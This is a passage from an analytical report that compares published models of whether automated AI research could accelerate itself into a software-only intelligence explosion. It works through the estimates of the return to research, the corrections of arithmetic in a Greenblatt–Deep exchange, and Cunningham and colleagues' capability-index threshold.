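| Smarter models | × 2, 1.1 or 1 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Gains after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Fixed compute for experiments | × 0.75 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Worsening returns | − 30% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

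With either lower value, 1.1 or 1, r drops below 1 at the hardware step. If the range still extends threefold on each side, the chance of acceleration falls from 58% to 31% with 1.1 and to 27% with 1.

The break-even value is 1.67 doublings of copies. Davidson and Houlden's evidence from small machine-learning experiments, which they trust more, gives 1.7. That would put r at 1.02, almost exactly at the threshold of 1. Their evidence from human productivity gives 2.5, which would put r at 1.5.

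A higher starting figure raises the final r, but r still depends on how many doublings a smarter model is worth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists published estimates of the returns to software research, with central values from 0.8 to 4. The estimate for language models is 1.89. Starting from 1.89 instead of 1.4 raises the final r to 1.6 if a smarter model is worth two doublings, but only to 0.89 if it is worth 1.1.

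The cut for experiments is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast the supply of useful experiments grew. With a labour share of 0.5, a cut of a quarter is right if that supply grew a third as fast as the research workforce. If it grew as fast as the workforce, the cut should be a half, which leaves r at 0.8. If it did not grow at all, there should be no cut, and r stays at 1.6.

Later evidence supports discounting estimates of r somewhat when hardware is fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that these estimates come from a period of rapid growth in compute, so they may credit software with gains that were possible only with more compute. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives large gains when training compute is high and relatively small ones when it is low.

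Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the initial training run improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Using the ratio of those two growth rates, 0.44, in place of 9/16 would lower Davidson and Houlden's final r to 0.94. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for ideas that suit large computers because they expected to have larger ones. AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could look for different ideas, in which case the discount is too large.

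### Greenblatt's data and Deep's formula

Greenblatt estimated that language-model algorithms become 3 to 4 times as efficient each year, including gains made after the main training run, and used 3.5. He assumed that research compute grew as fast as training compute, at fourfold a year. The number of people working on language models had roughly tripled each year, but their average quality had fallen, so he counted the increase as a doubling of equally good researchers. At λ = 0.7, that doubling is equivalent to a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

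He also needed weights for labour and compute. He judged, from poll answers and his own guesses, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. That gives compute an exponent of log₁₀ 2.5, or about 0.4, and leaves 0.6 for labour.

Deep put these numbers into Epoch AI's production function, assuming steady growth:

growth of research effort = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.84

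λ/β = ln 3.5 / 0.84 = 1.5

1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90

The last line multiplies by the labour share because only labour grows when the loop runs on a fixed stock of chips. A result of 0.90 means progress slows down. If algorithms improve fourfold a year instead, the result is 0.99, almost at the threshold.

A small arithmetic error changed the conclusion. Deep first gave 1.6 instead of 1.5, which put the fourfold case at 1.05, and later could not work out where the 1.6 had come from. Dividing by 0.79 gives 1.6, and Deep's comment lists 0.79 as the growth of research effort, although the correct sum is 0.84. The result is also sensitive to the poll answers. If losing nine-tenths of their compute slowed researchers threefold instead of 2.5-fold, the 0.90 figure would fall to 0.72.

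### The error in Greenblatt's first version

Greenblatt had originally asked whether doubling labour would more than double the rate of algorithmic progress. He wrote each year's improvement as a constant k multiplied by the year's growth in inputs:

3.5 = k × 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, so k = 1.52

Doubling labour would then multiply progress by 1.52 × 2^0.6, or 2.3. Since this is more than 2, he concluded that progress would accelerate.

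Deep pointed out that k depends on the period used to measure growth. The same trends measured over six months give a k of 1.23, and doubling labour then multiplies progress by 1.87, which is less than 2. The choice to double labour is also arbitrary. With k at 1.52, quadrupling labour multiplies progress by about 3.5, which is less than 4. Dividing one growth rate by another avoids both problems, because changing the period scales both rates by the same factor. Greenblatt accepted the correction.

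### Copies counted as speed

Deep's estimate of 0.90 assumes that each doubling of training efficiency doubles the output of AI labour. Greenblatt replied that one could allow for a different conversion by multiplying efficiency growth by the right factor. His earlier estimate of that factor was between 1.0 and 1.1, which gives 0.90 to 0.99. But Davidson had argued that a doubling of efficiency was worth about two doublings of parallel labour, so Greenblatt used a factor of 2 and got 1.8.

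The 1.8 mixes copies with speed-ups because the 1.6 in the labour data is a speed-up. In the same units, Davidson's two doublings are a factor of 1.4, and the result is 1.26.

This correction is this report's own and does not appear in the exchange. Counting everything in copies confirms it. Labour then doubles each year and its exponent is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which gives 1.24. The small difference arises because Greenblatt rounded 2^0.7 down to 1.6.

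| Yearly gain in efficiency | No conversion | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 2 (mixed units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.79 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.90 | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| 4-fold | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.99 |
| 10-fold | 1.65 | 2.31 | 3.30 |

For yearly gains in Greenblatt's range of 3- to 4-fold, whether the loop accelerates depends on the conversion from training efficiency to copies. At a yearly gain of 3.5-fold, the break-even is 1.59 doublings of copies for each doubling of training efficiency, close to the 1.67 in Davidson and Houlden's calculation. The last row uses Anson Ho's estimate for Epoch AI. With gains that fast, the loop would accelerate even if each doubling of training efficiency gave only one doubling of copies.

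The similar break-even points are partly a coincidence. Greenblatt and Deep deduct much more for compute growth than Davidson and Houlden do, but they deduct nothing for fixed hardware or worsening returns. Applying both of these missing deductions to 1.26 would reduce it to 0.50. Greenblatt accepted that r would fall as software approached its limits, but he expected most of the fall to come late. After the exchange, he raised his probability of a software-only explosion from about 50% to perhaps 60%, mainly because he had undervalued smarter models.

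The corrected result also depends on λ, falling to 1.06 at λ = 0.55 and to 0.83 at λ = 0.4. A lower λ reduces the value of every future copy but does not change the past growth in compute, which accounted for most of the growth in Greenblatt's inputs. Davidson had expected a lower λ to make acceleration slightly more likely, because it reduces the effective past growth of human labour. If extra experiments have the same diminishing returns as extra researchers, λ cancels out and the result is 1.55 for any λ.

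### A threshold of 15% per point

Greenblatt, Deep, Davidson and Houlden all ask what would happen after AI systems took over the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain itself, and their rough answer in September 2026 is no.

The estimate measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Two of the three terms in the condition come from past data, so only the response of research effort to capabilities is left to estimate. The estimate assumes that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so the return to research is 1. Across models, ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling, and the estimate assumes that better algorithms have the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more ECI point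 raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The published estimate of the actual effect compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff reported that a third model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over the 16 points gives about 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs for progress to accelerate itself.

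Correcting some of the errors in this comparison would make the loop look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies to people's own tasks, and research effort rises by less than that because it depends on experiments as well as labour. They leave out growth in the compute that runs AI researchers, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth of inputs would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

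Other uncertainties could reverse this conclusion. The highest estimate of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. At that rate, with inputs still tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated effect of 9% per point. That 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the effect may have changed recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the effect per point would already be 15%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect is increasing. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

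### How their model treats copies and quality

Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single measure of research effort, and any crowding affects how quickly that effort produces improvements. They don't choose a value for λ. Because they estimate the return to research from past growth rates, λ cancels, provided that AI researchers crowd one another as much as the past mix of people and experiments did. They measure labour by the number of researchers rather than by speed-ups, which avoids the mismatch in Greenblatt's 1.8.

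Cunningham and colleagues convert quality to copies by writing AI labour as C^γ × K, where C is the exponential of ECI, K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, and γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. One more ECI point is worth 16% to 35% more copies. Multiplying γ by 6.5 gives the value of each doubling of training efficiency, which is 1.0 to 1.95 doublings of copies. This range runs from just below Davidson's cross-check of 1.1 to just below his original 2. It does not settle the disagreement, because it contains the break-even values of 1.59 and 1.67. Cunningham and colleagues caution that γ comes from studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

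In this version, the effect of capabilities on research effort is γ multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Even at γ = 0.3, that share would have to exceed about half for the effect to pass the 15% threshold, and at γ = 0.15 no share would be large enough. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. The loop could therefore strengthen a lot as companies spend more on AI researchers, even if each new model brought no larger gain than the last.

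Their main calculation leaves out improvements in runtime efficiency, which they treat separately in an appendix. These add a second loop, because cheaper copies do more research on both training and runtime efficiency. The two loops together could pass the threshold even when the main loop alone falls short. But they think the second loop is currently weak, based on a METR experiment in which AI agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, then made almost no further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. People kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% speed-up. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence about larger efforts.

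In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a smarter AI system helps only by doing more research with the compute that runs it. They leave the gain from choosing better experiments for future work. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates this gain by comparing AI systems' research taste with that of human experts. It estimates that taste, measured as a multiplier on experimental compute, doubles with every 4.6 ECI points, or rises by about 15% per point.

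If experiments have a weight of one-half, taste adds about 7.5% per point to research effort. Adding the estimated 9% gives about 16%, just over the threshold. The sum may count some gains twice, because Anthropic's staff may have included better choices of experiments in their fourfold figure. *TasteVal* also reports that its estimate raises the probability of an explosion driven by taste alone from 51% to 88% in the AI Futures Model. Under one set of parameters, that model had assumed about 8 points per doubling.

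*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* sets separate conditions for efficiency and capability, so it doesn't need to convert quality into copies. Its central estimates meet both conditions. Each doubling of cumulative research raises efficiency slightly more than twofold and raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research about elevenfold, and twofold would be enough in each case. But the 95% intervals for both returns include 1, which corresponds to a doubling. Only the capability condition holds in 37% of the simulations, and only the efficiency condition holds in 7%, so a loop of this kind is more likely to fail because efficiency gains are too small than because capability gains are.
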